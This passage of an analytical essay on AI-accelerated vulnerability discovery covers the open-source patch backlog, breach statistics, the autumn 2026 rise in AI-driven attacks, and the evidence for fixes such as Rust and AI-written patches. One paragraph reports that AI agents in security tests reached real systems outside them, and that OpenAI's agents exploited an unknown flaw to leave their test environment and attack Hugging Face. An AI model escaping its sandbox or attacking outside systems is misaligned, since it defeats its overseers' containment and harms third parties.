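Defenders also lose their lead on a flaw if an attacker happens to find it first. The estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, 5.7% a year, comes from a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND of zero-days that their owners had kept secret. If r is the chance of rediscovery in a year and the risk is constant, the chance over d days is

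1 − (1 − r)^(d/365).

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including flaws in Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that someone else independently finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, a higher rate than RAND's. Many people search those programs and report what they find. RAND's sample may have had a lower rate because the owners of secret exploits have reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice.

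| Chance in a year | Chance in 90 days | Chance in 90 days if the risk is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 3.9% | 33% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 5.4% | 42% |

The tenfold increase is an assumption, since nobody has published a current rate. The PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks suggests that rediscovery has become more common, but one case isn't enough to tell by how much. By November, maintainers had yet to patch nearly 4,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Other people would find about 64 of those in 90 days at RAND's rate, or about 600 at ten times the risk. But if Schneier's 2014 argument is right, frequent rediscovery would also make each early repair more valuable.

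### Who is left out?

Small open-source projects got much less from Glasswing than the large partners did. Anthropic initially promised 25 times as much in credits as in donations, and credits pay for finding flaws or drafting patches but not for a volunteer's time to review them. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another $35 million for open-source developers, also in credits.

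Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, although by Mosk's count individual researchers found more than half of the vulnerabilities published since January 2024. They can now get some access, because in October Anthropic moved to the three levels described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can apply for the lowest level, which covers checking and triaging vulnerabilities. Only organisations can get the next level, which covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must be at least a year old and have two certified testers to qualify. These restrictions could slow useful work, because researchers often need an exploit to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious. But without such checks, a criminal could get access by claiming to be a researcher.

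Chinese and Russian firms can't apply. That also affects people in other countries, because many use Chinese routers and cameras, and attackers assemble large networks of such devices to launch further attacks. Chinese developers are also setting up their own restricted access. According to eWeek, Z.ai reserved GLM-5.3's most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners and has published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

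Even approved organisations depend on the US government for access. The government used export controls to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

Other critics think restricting access has already failed, because open-weight models make the same abilities available to everyone. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes one, Gallagher, who expects cheap open-weight tools to do the most harm to networked cameras, door controls and heating systems. Owners of these systems often don't know what equipment they have and seldom patch it. Giving manufacturers earlier access would help only if somebody then installed the fixes.

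## Do more zero-days matter when most break-ins use other means?

Finding flaws before attackers do helps little if attackers rarely need new ones. Criminals can already buy a stolen password, talk an employee into resetting one, or use an old flaw that the target hasn't patched. A zero-day is harder to get and loses value once a fix comes out. After breaking in, criminals still have to find valuable data, avoid detection and collect a ransom. A gang that already has more ways in than it has time to use would gain little from more zero-days.

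Attackers use very few of the flaws that vendors disclose. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, an analysis by Cisco's threat intelligence unit Talos, counts 975 flaws in Microsoft's September update, of which attackers had exploited three, or 0.3%. For October, Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, gives one out of 1,415, or less than 0.1%. These figures cover only attacks known around the time of each release, and nobody can yet know what share of this year's flaws attackers will eventually exploit. VulnCheck's general estimate is higher, at 1.4%.

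Exploitation has also grown much more slowly than disclosure. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) found that by the end of September the number of CVE records had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's KEV catalogue had risen 37%. Additions had grown 30% the year before, so this year's total was only about 5% higher than it would have been if that growth rate had continued. A third of this year's additions were flaws from 2025 or earlier, though some could have been only a few months old when added.

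### How break-ins begin

Exploited flaws are the most common single starting point for break-ins, though most break-ins start in other ways. In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of breaches started with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the share at 32% for the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025.

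| How attackers got in | Verizon, 2025 report | Verizon, 2026 report | Mandiant, 2024 | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 20% | 31% | Most common | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| Voice phishing | — | — | — | 11% |
| Earlier break-in by another group | — | — | 8% | 10% |
| Email phishing | — | — | 14% | 6% |

Credentials are passwords and other login details, and phishing means tricking people into handing over access. Verizon's figures cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Mandiant counts only those of its own investigations in which it could identify how the attacker got in. It counts a break-in as an exploit if the flaw used has a CVE number. If the first sign of an attack is a login with a valid password, Mandiant usually records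 stolen credentials, even though the attacker may have stolen the password by exploiting a flaw somewhere else.

The rise in Verizon's share of breaches that began with an exploit, from 20% to 31%, probably reflects a real increase in such breaches. If their number had stayed the same, the number of other breaches would have had to fall by 44%, but Security Point Break reports that the volume of threats grew. The fall in breaches that began with stolen credentials is less certain, because Verizon now counts pretexting (tricking someone with an invented story) separately.

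AI probably did little to cause the increase, because Verizon's data predate this year's surge in discoveries, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon mainly blames slow patching. Exploits had also topped Mandiant's list six years in a row.

Figures for shorter periods vary more. Cisco Talos found that attackers got in by exploiting internet-facing applications in nearly 40% of the cases it handled in the last quarter of 2025. In the next quarter, phishing seems to have become the most common way in again, for the first time since spring 2025. One large campaign can change a quarter's figures, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

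### How many zero-days attackers use

Both reports count old and new flaws together. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts zero-days separately. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with an exploit rose by half in one year, so most of that rise must have come from known flaws or from attackers using a few zero-days against more victims.

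Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days to a type of attacker. Companies that sell spyware to governments, or their customers, used 18 of those 42, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Charrier and colleagues attribute at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and nine to criminals, up from five for criminals in 2024. Spyware customers often want to read one particular person's phone. This can severely harm a journalist or a dissident, but people targeted this way would rarely appear in statistics about break-ins at companies.

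The number of zero-days also doesn't measure the number of attacks. Zero-days in phones rose from 9 to 15 in 2025, partly because better defences forced some attackers to combine three or more flaws to get in. Researchers also uncovered more of these combinations in full. A higher count can therefore mean that a product has become harder to attack.

### Would cheaper exploits change what attackers do?

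Attackers may have used few zero-days because they were expensive. Let F be the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit, n the number of victims an attacker can reach before the exploit stops working, and c the other costs per victim. If p is the cost per victim of the cheapest alternative, such as buying passwords, an attacker who wants to make money will prefer the exploit when

F/n + c < p.

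Suppose an exploit costs $200,000 and works on 50 victims, using it costs another $500 per victim, and a break-in with bought passwords costs $1,000. Each break-in with the exploit then costs $4,500, so the attacker buys passwords. If AI cuts the price of the exploit to $2,000, that cost falls to $540 and the attacker switches. But if using the exploit costs another $1,200 per victim, the attacker will keep buying passwords even if the exploit itself is free. These figures are invented, but they show why cheaper exploits could lead some attackers to switch methods and have no effect on others.

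Browsers provide some evidence that attackers turn away from targets that become harder to exploit. They were a favourite target in 2021 and 2022 but accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025. Charrier and colleagues think this suggests that stronger protections are working, although they also think attackers have become better at hiding. If the protections did drive attackers away, some should return if AI makes flaws easier to exploit.

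That had not clearly happened by the end of September. The share of the year's KEV flaws that CISA listed on the day of publication stayed in its usual range, at 29% compared with 27% in 2025. Rosendahl's conclusion that "we are not living in a zero-day apocalypse right now" is fair, but the list itself grew. If new flaws made up the same proportion of it in both years, the number of same-day listings rose by nearly half.

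Rapid7's figures for July to September also show little sign of a switch. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that the company tracked 43 newly exploited flaws rated High or Critical in that period, while issuers published about 20,200 records with those ratings. AI played an operational role in the activity described in 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 followed, and people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said company boards often confuse the explosion in discovery with an explosion in exploitation, "which hasn't materialized".

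These data are only a weak test of the cost argument. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could write Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each, came out just a few weeks before the period ended at the end of September, so criminals had little time to use it.

AI agents that can find new flaws don't necessarily use them. During security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic means such as exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But Lbath and colleagues describe a July case in which OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to leave their test environment, then attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A plausible explanation is that agents, like criminals, try the easy ways first. If so, more zero-days would matter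 most against well-defended organisations, where the easy ways fail.

### One flaw, many victims

In the formula, an exploit that reaches more victims is worth more. At 5,000 victims, the $200,000 exploit costs $40 per victim, so the attacker would buy it even without AI. Exploits for mail servers, firewalls and remote-access devices can reach many victims because thousands of organisations run the same product and connect it to the internet. Attackers who take over a firewall can often reach the machines behind it.

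The flaws that attackers exploit fit this explanation. Charrier and colleagues found that 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025 were in business products, the highest number and share so far. Of those 43, 21 were in security and networking products. Of the 43 exploited flaws that Rapid7 tracked this summer, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user. Networking equipment made up 27% of KEV additions in Rosendahl's analysis, slightly more than before.

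Two cases from September involved products that control access to whole networks. Arghire's *Active Exploitation Triggers Emergency Patch for Cisco ISE Zero-Day* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login of Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which companies use to decide who may join their networks. Cisco Talos' *Active exploitation of Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in a program that manages firewalls.

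A few zero-days can do far more harm than their number suggests. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Criminals were exploiting the Oracle flaw by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and stole documents from many organisations. In late September they emailed the victims' executives to demand money. The program they used to load their tools onto Oracle servers was the malware that Mandiant saw most often that year.

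The best evidence against the objection comes from 2025, when the 90 zero-days equaled only about 0.2% of the year's CVE records, yet three of them topped the list of the most exploited flaws. If AI gave criminals just ten more like these, the effect could be larger than that of the thousands of flaws nobody attacks.

Patching still matters in these cases. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the patch, and six more used it afterwards. Mandiant's colleagues at Google saw at least two groups exploit the Microsoft flaw before its patch and three more after it. Installing the patches faster would have prevented some of the later attacks, but not the first ones.

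### Does better login security push attackers towards flaws?

Many companies now require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, which makes a stolen password less useful. If this pushes attackers towards software flaws, the share of break-ins that use stolen credentials should fall and the share that use exploits should rise. Both changes appear in Verizon's figures, and the share using stolen credentials also fell in Mandiant's.

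But many attackers seem to have turned to deception instead. Voice phishing became the second most common way in, at 11% of Mandiant's cases. One group called companies' help desks, pretended to be employees, and asked for new passwords or changes to the second login step, which would let them log in without a zero-day.

Access to cloud services depends heavily on logins, so the effect should be visible there. SecurityWeek reports that only 6% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated began with exploits, while 23% began with voice phishing and 16% with stolen credentials. Login security is also far from complete. Help Net Security reports that only 23% of the outside suppliers in Verizon's data had fully fixed gaps in their use of a second login step.

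Better logins may still push some attackers towards software flaws, particularly those who can't impersonate an employee by phone. Testing this properly would require following the same organisations before and after they improved their logins, and comparing them with similar organisations that didn't. The yearly figures for the share of break-ins that use flaws come from different sets of victims, so they can't separate this effect from slow patching or one large campaign.

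### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws rise in line with discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

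*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated hacking frameworks that security professionals had designed to test their own systems. Attackers combined these with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The frameworks search thoroughly, learn quickly from failed attempts and cost little to run, but they also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can detect them easily for now.

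The agency found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs. This suggests that zero-days in widely used products played a small part, since no patch exists for them yet. Some zero-day attacks can still be stopped, though, by measures such as limiting what is connected to the internet.

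On 5 December, the FBI described similar attacks. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to October or earlier and lists typical signs of an AI agent: very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of credentials found along the way. None of these requires an unknown flaw. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

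No public count seems to divide this autumn's attacks into zero-days, known flaws and credentials. The agencies' descriptions suggest that most of the increase involved familiar weaknesses that attackers could find and use faster. PHP2Shell was an exception, because attempts to exploit it began four days before the fix, but there were few confirmed break-ins.

However, an attack without a zero-day may still depend on AI finding an unknown flaw. Suppose an agent searching a company's own website finds an SQL injection flaw like those in the program Gaynor helped to fix. Nobody knew about the flaw and no fix exists, but it will probably never get a CVE number because only one company runs the code. The company would call it a familiar kind of mistake, and Mandiant counts break-ins through SQL injection outside its "exploit" category. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, it could therefore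 cause many more break-ins without raising the number of zero-days or KEV entries.

### What the attack records miss

Attack records would be slow to show an increase in zero-days. Victims first have to notice the break-in, which took a median of 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 cases and 122 days in those involving espionage. About 12% of all cases went unnoticed for more than six months. Investigators then have to work out how the attackers got in, and sometimes they can't.

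Most routers and firewalls can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders on ordinary computers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network is too low. Totals for past years also change as investigators discover more cases. Google first counted 75 zero-days for 2024 and later raised the number to 78, according to VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*.

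How much a quiet record proves depends on how many attacks would normally have come to light by now. Suppose m zero-day cases would normally become known in some period, and investigators see k. If cases occur independently and at random, the result is

e^m / 2^k

times as likely if the true rate is unchanged as if it has doubled.

At Google's 2025 rate, attackers start using about 15 new zero-days every two months. If about half are discovered quickly, the expected number of discovered cases (m) is roughly 8, and seeing 8 cases is 12 times as likely at the normal rate as at double that rate. If only about one in eight is discovered quickly, m is roughly 2, and seeing 2 cases is less than twice as likely at the normal rate as at double that rate.

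Mass attacks by criminals are closer to the first case. They hit decoy servers, lock up victims' files or bring ransom demands, so security companies often notice within days. The lack of any sign of a huge wave of criminal zero-day attacks by September is good evidence that there wasn't one. Espionage is closer to the second case, and spies could be using twice as many zero-days as last year without this autumn's records showing it. Mandiant's and Verizon's 2027 reports should have the first annual figures that cover most of the surge.

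## What could raise the rate of repair?

Nobody can yet tell whether attackers are using many more zero-days, but most of the flaws that AI companies have reported to open-source projects are still unfixed. Maintainers could fix more flaws each month (μ in the earlier model), or developers could add fewer (η). Users could install fixes sooner, and engineers could design systems so that each unfixed flaw does less harm.

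Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures of these kinds. Strong evidence had to show better security in real use, with confirmation from a second organisation or several years of data, and could not come only from a company selling the measure. Moderate evidence was any other measured result on real software that didn't come only from a seller. They graded the rest as weak. Nobody has tested any of the measures against attackers who use AI. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the cases below.

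| What changes | Measure | Evidence | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fixes | AI-written fixes with human review | Moderate | Months |
| More fixes | Automatic checking of fixes | Weak | Months |
| More fixes | Proof required with each report | Weak | Months |
| Fewer flaws | Memory-safe languages | Strong | Years |
| Fewer flaws | Removal of exposed code | Moderate | Months |
| Fewer flaws | Machine-checked proofs | Weak | Years for most software |
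| Faster installation | Automatic updates | Moderate | Months, or years if devices need replacing |
| Less harm | Isolation of components | Moderate | Years |
| Less harm | Isolation of systems that get no updates | Weak | Months |

### When is an AI-written fix correct?

A correct fix removes the cause of a flaw and leaves the rest of the program working as before. Automatic tests usually confirm only that the program compiles, that the original proof of the flaw no longer works and that the project's existing tests still pass. Suppose a program crashes because it miscounts and writes one byte past the end of a 100-byte area of memory. Enlarging the area to 101 bytes would stop the crash and pass every test. But the miscount would remain, and other code that relies on the same count could still overflow.

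Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) measured how often this happens. The team, based at Georgia Tech, gave ten combinations of AI model and agent software 63 crashes caused by flaws planted for the DARPA contest, then reviewed the 630 resulting patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 (71%), compared with 33 (52%) for a 2025 model. But between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Of 145 such patches, 55 changed or broke something else in the program and 38 stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

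The password-manager company 1Password tested AI models on harder cases. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the results for 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent flaws, including Copy Fail, that each required changes in several places to fix fully. Only 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in place.

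Some of the prompts gave wrong information about the flaw, which lowered the average. Of the patches written with only correct guidance, 31% were clean, compared with 15% of those written with wrong guidance. 1Password acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may also have held the models back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out newer models such as Mythos. The results are therefore a better guide to the ways difficult fixes go wrong than to how often today's best models fail.

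Each attempt at a fix cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At one clean fix in four attempts, the computing costs roughly $8 to $11 per clean fix, which is less than the cost of working out which of the four is clean.

People also write bad fixes. The earlier figure of about 7% incomplete security fixes comes from Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), which covered 682 open-source projects. It also found that nearly 5% of the fixes harmed the software. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) attributes incomplete fixes to developers being misled by superficial signs of the crash, overlooking similar code elsewhere, or introducing a new mistake after the fix.

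The 7% and the 53.9% are not directly comparable. Li and Paxson counted fixes that projects had already accepted, while 1Password counted raw attempts, most of which a careful reviewer would reject.

### AI-written fixes in use

AI-written fixes do much better in real use, where further checks remove many of the bad ones. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, a system of AI agents that search the company's own services for flaws. The agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service, and succeeded with 19.5% of them. They write all the fixes and test them against the flaw and the service's normal behaviour, and people review important changes. OpenAI reports that it rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, but doesn't say how many there were. The rate also excludes any incomplete fix that nobody has noticed, so it doesn't show that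 the agents do better than Li and Paxson's developers.

OpenAI had also mobilised more than 250 people to work on its own code. Google's agent CodeMender has the harder job of fixing other people's software. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that open-source projects had accepted 72 of the agent's security fixes in six months, and that researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. It doesn't give the number of patches sent, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

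Since July 2026, Google has attached CodeMender's patches to some reports from its fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). The patches cover memory errors in C and C++ programs. Google doesn't send them to projects that restrict AI-written code, and its engineers review each patch during the trial. OSS-Fuzz is a promising place to start because each report includes an input that triggers the flaw and goes to a project that signed up for the service.

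Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from the Patch the Planet programme. But maintainers have fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. If the merged patches account for all those fixes, the programme has proposed patches for only about a third of those flaws.

AI could also help with backports. Kernel maintainers merged every backport submitted from PortGPT, an AI agent built for this work, though there were only nine. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently compared PortGPT with other tools. It succeeded in 80% of the 45 cases that the researchers could test by running the program. In a larger comparison, the best tool's success rate was 85.2% when the fix needed no changes, but 24.0% when the old code had a different structure. Even the best tool failed in one such case, where a Linux fix relied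 on a data structure that did not exist in GrapheneOS, a phone system built on Linux. The new setting had to pass through a chain of four functions instead. AI can therefore handle many routine backports for maintainers, but the difficult ones still need someone who knows both versions.

More checking could make AI-written fixes safer. Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches from several agents, and three candidates were usually enough to match or beat the best single agent. In another test, cited by Lbath and colleagues, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading on 85% of fixes. If 20 of 100 patches that pass the tests were wrong, and the judge were right 85% of the time about both good and bad patches, it would accept 68 good patches and 3 bad ones, so about 4% of the accepted patches would be wrong. But a judge similar to the model that wrote the patch may overlook the same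 mistakes.

### Fewer flaws to fix

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most code from reading or writing outside its allotted memory. Google began using Rust for new Android code and left much of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) also compares flaws per line, which matters because a falling share could mean only that other flaws had become more common. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and found it before release. The rate for C and C++ was roughly 1,000 per million lines. The gap is probably too large to be explained by people having had longer to search the older code. Rust also saves maintainers' time. Changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and Google reversed medium and large Rust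 changes about a quarter as often.

These languages do little to prevent other mistakes, such as those behind most of curl's vulnerabilities this year, and they don't repair old code. A quicker option for old C code is to have the compiler add checks on memory access. CodeMender added the annotations needed for these checks to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw once used against iPhones, along with most similar flaws in the annotated parts.

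Developers can also remove code that attackers can reach and users don't need. Ordinary programs could reach Copy Fail only because of an interface that developers had opened in 2015, so a kernel built without that interface would not have been exposed. Researchers cited by Lbath and colleagues cut the kernel code open to attack by 50% to 85% by including only the parts that a given machine needs. Anthropic used Claude to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Someone still has to check that nobody depends on the removed feature. The survey report described by OpenSSF also advises teams to cut outside components they don't need.

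A machine-checked proof can rule out a type of mistake without anyone finding each example. Anthropic reports proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries cannot crash, provided the input stays within set limits. This is a much stronger result than a scan that finds nothing. However, a proof covers only the property it states. A no-crash proof would not have caught wolfSSL's forged-certificate flaw, which caused no crash. Most past failures of verified systems occurred where they connected to unverified code.

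Reducing the number of new flaws doesn't clear a backlog quickly. Suppose again that AI makes discovery ten times faster in the earlier example, where developers add 20 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 15. If developers added only 13 a month, searchers would find about 870 old flaws, and maintainers, clearing 2 of them a month, would need about 36 years. If maintainers could instead fix 30 a month while developers still added 20, they would clear about 800 old flaws at 10 a month, in just under 7 years. The total is lower because more flaws stay latent when developers add more. With both changes, maintainers would clear 870 at 17 a month, in a little over 4 years.

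### Faster installation

Automatic updates install fixes without waiting for users to act. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers that Lbath and colleagues cite, half had the fix after 27 days if the program updated itself silently, and after 41 days if users had to install the update. If installation continued at the same rate, 10% of the first group and 22% of the second would still be vulnerable after 90 days. The real figures are probably higher, because the rate usually falls over time.

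Software projects can automate updates to their outside components too. Projects accepted 65% of the security updates that one such service proposed, and 3% of the updates prevented the program from building. That failure rate is low given how many teams postpone fixes for fear of breaking something, but an update can also cause problems that appear only when the program runs. Suppliers can limit the damage by updating a few machines first. After November's outages, few hospitals or banks are likely to accept automatic updates without a precaution like this.

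A supplier that already has an update system could make updates automatic within months. Devices without an update system need replacing, which can take decades in industry.

### Less harm from an open flaw

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach through a flaw. Chrome's Site Isolation runs pages from different websites in separate processes, so that a malicious page can't easily read data from a bank's page. Site Isolation covers 94 reported flaws that let one site reach another's data, and new reports of this kind fell from nine to two in six months. The numbers are small, but the protection also works against flaws nobody has found yet. Adding isolation to an existing program is slow, because engineers have to separate each component and decide what it may still exchange with the others.

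Equipment that will never get a fix can only be replaced or kept out of attackers' reach. Government guidance recommends cutting such equipment off from other systems, but no one has measured how much this helps. Using AI to catch intruders is also unproven. In one test scenario, AI systems that sorted security alerts missed at least 40% of those caused by attacks.

### Reporting rules and money

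Google and GitHub now require proof of the flaw with reports to some of their reward programmes, but neither has published data on the effect. The rule should reduce invalid reports, since the finder has to do the checking, but it could also exclude real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders who use AI also send a proposed fix. However, most projects in the GitHub study ignored reports that included both proof and a fix, and a bad patch, like the one suggested to curl, can make matters worse.

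Projects fix a larger share of reported flaws when they have asked to be scanned. OSS-Fuzz, which projects sign up for, has a much higher fix rate than syzbot, which sends reports unrequested. Part of the difference may be that projects with time to spare are more likely to sign up. Opt-in scanning still lets maintainers choose when to receive reports, and new services can start within months.

Lbath and colleagues want funders to put more money into review, patches and backports than into finding more flaws. This is their own untested inference, but it follows from the backlog of unfixed reports. Some funding is moving toward repair. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes funding intended to help maintainers deploy fixes, and Axios's *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet.

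Repairs would cost little compared with spending on AI. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,216 reports without outside review, and about 3,050 are unfixed. If each report takes 11 hours of checking, patching and release work at $150 an hour, dealing with the unfixed ones would cost about $5 million, one-twentieth of the usage credits that Anthropic first promised for Glasswing.

Finding the people is harder. Digital Trends' *The maker of ChatGPT wants to make open source projects less of* reports that Trail of Bits put a fifth of its staff on the opening sprint of Patch the Planet, which covered just over 30 projects, while Anthropic sent reports to 680. Outside engineers can check a proof or test a patch within weeks of being hired, but learning a program well enough to approve changes to it can take years.
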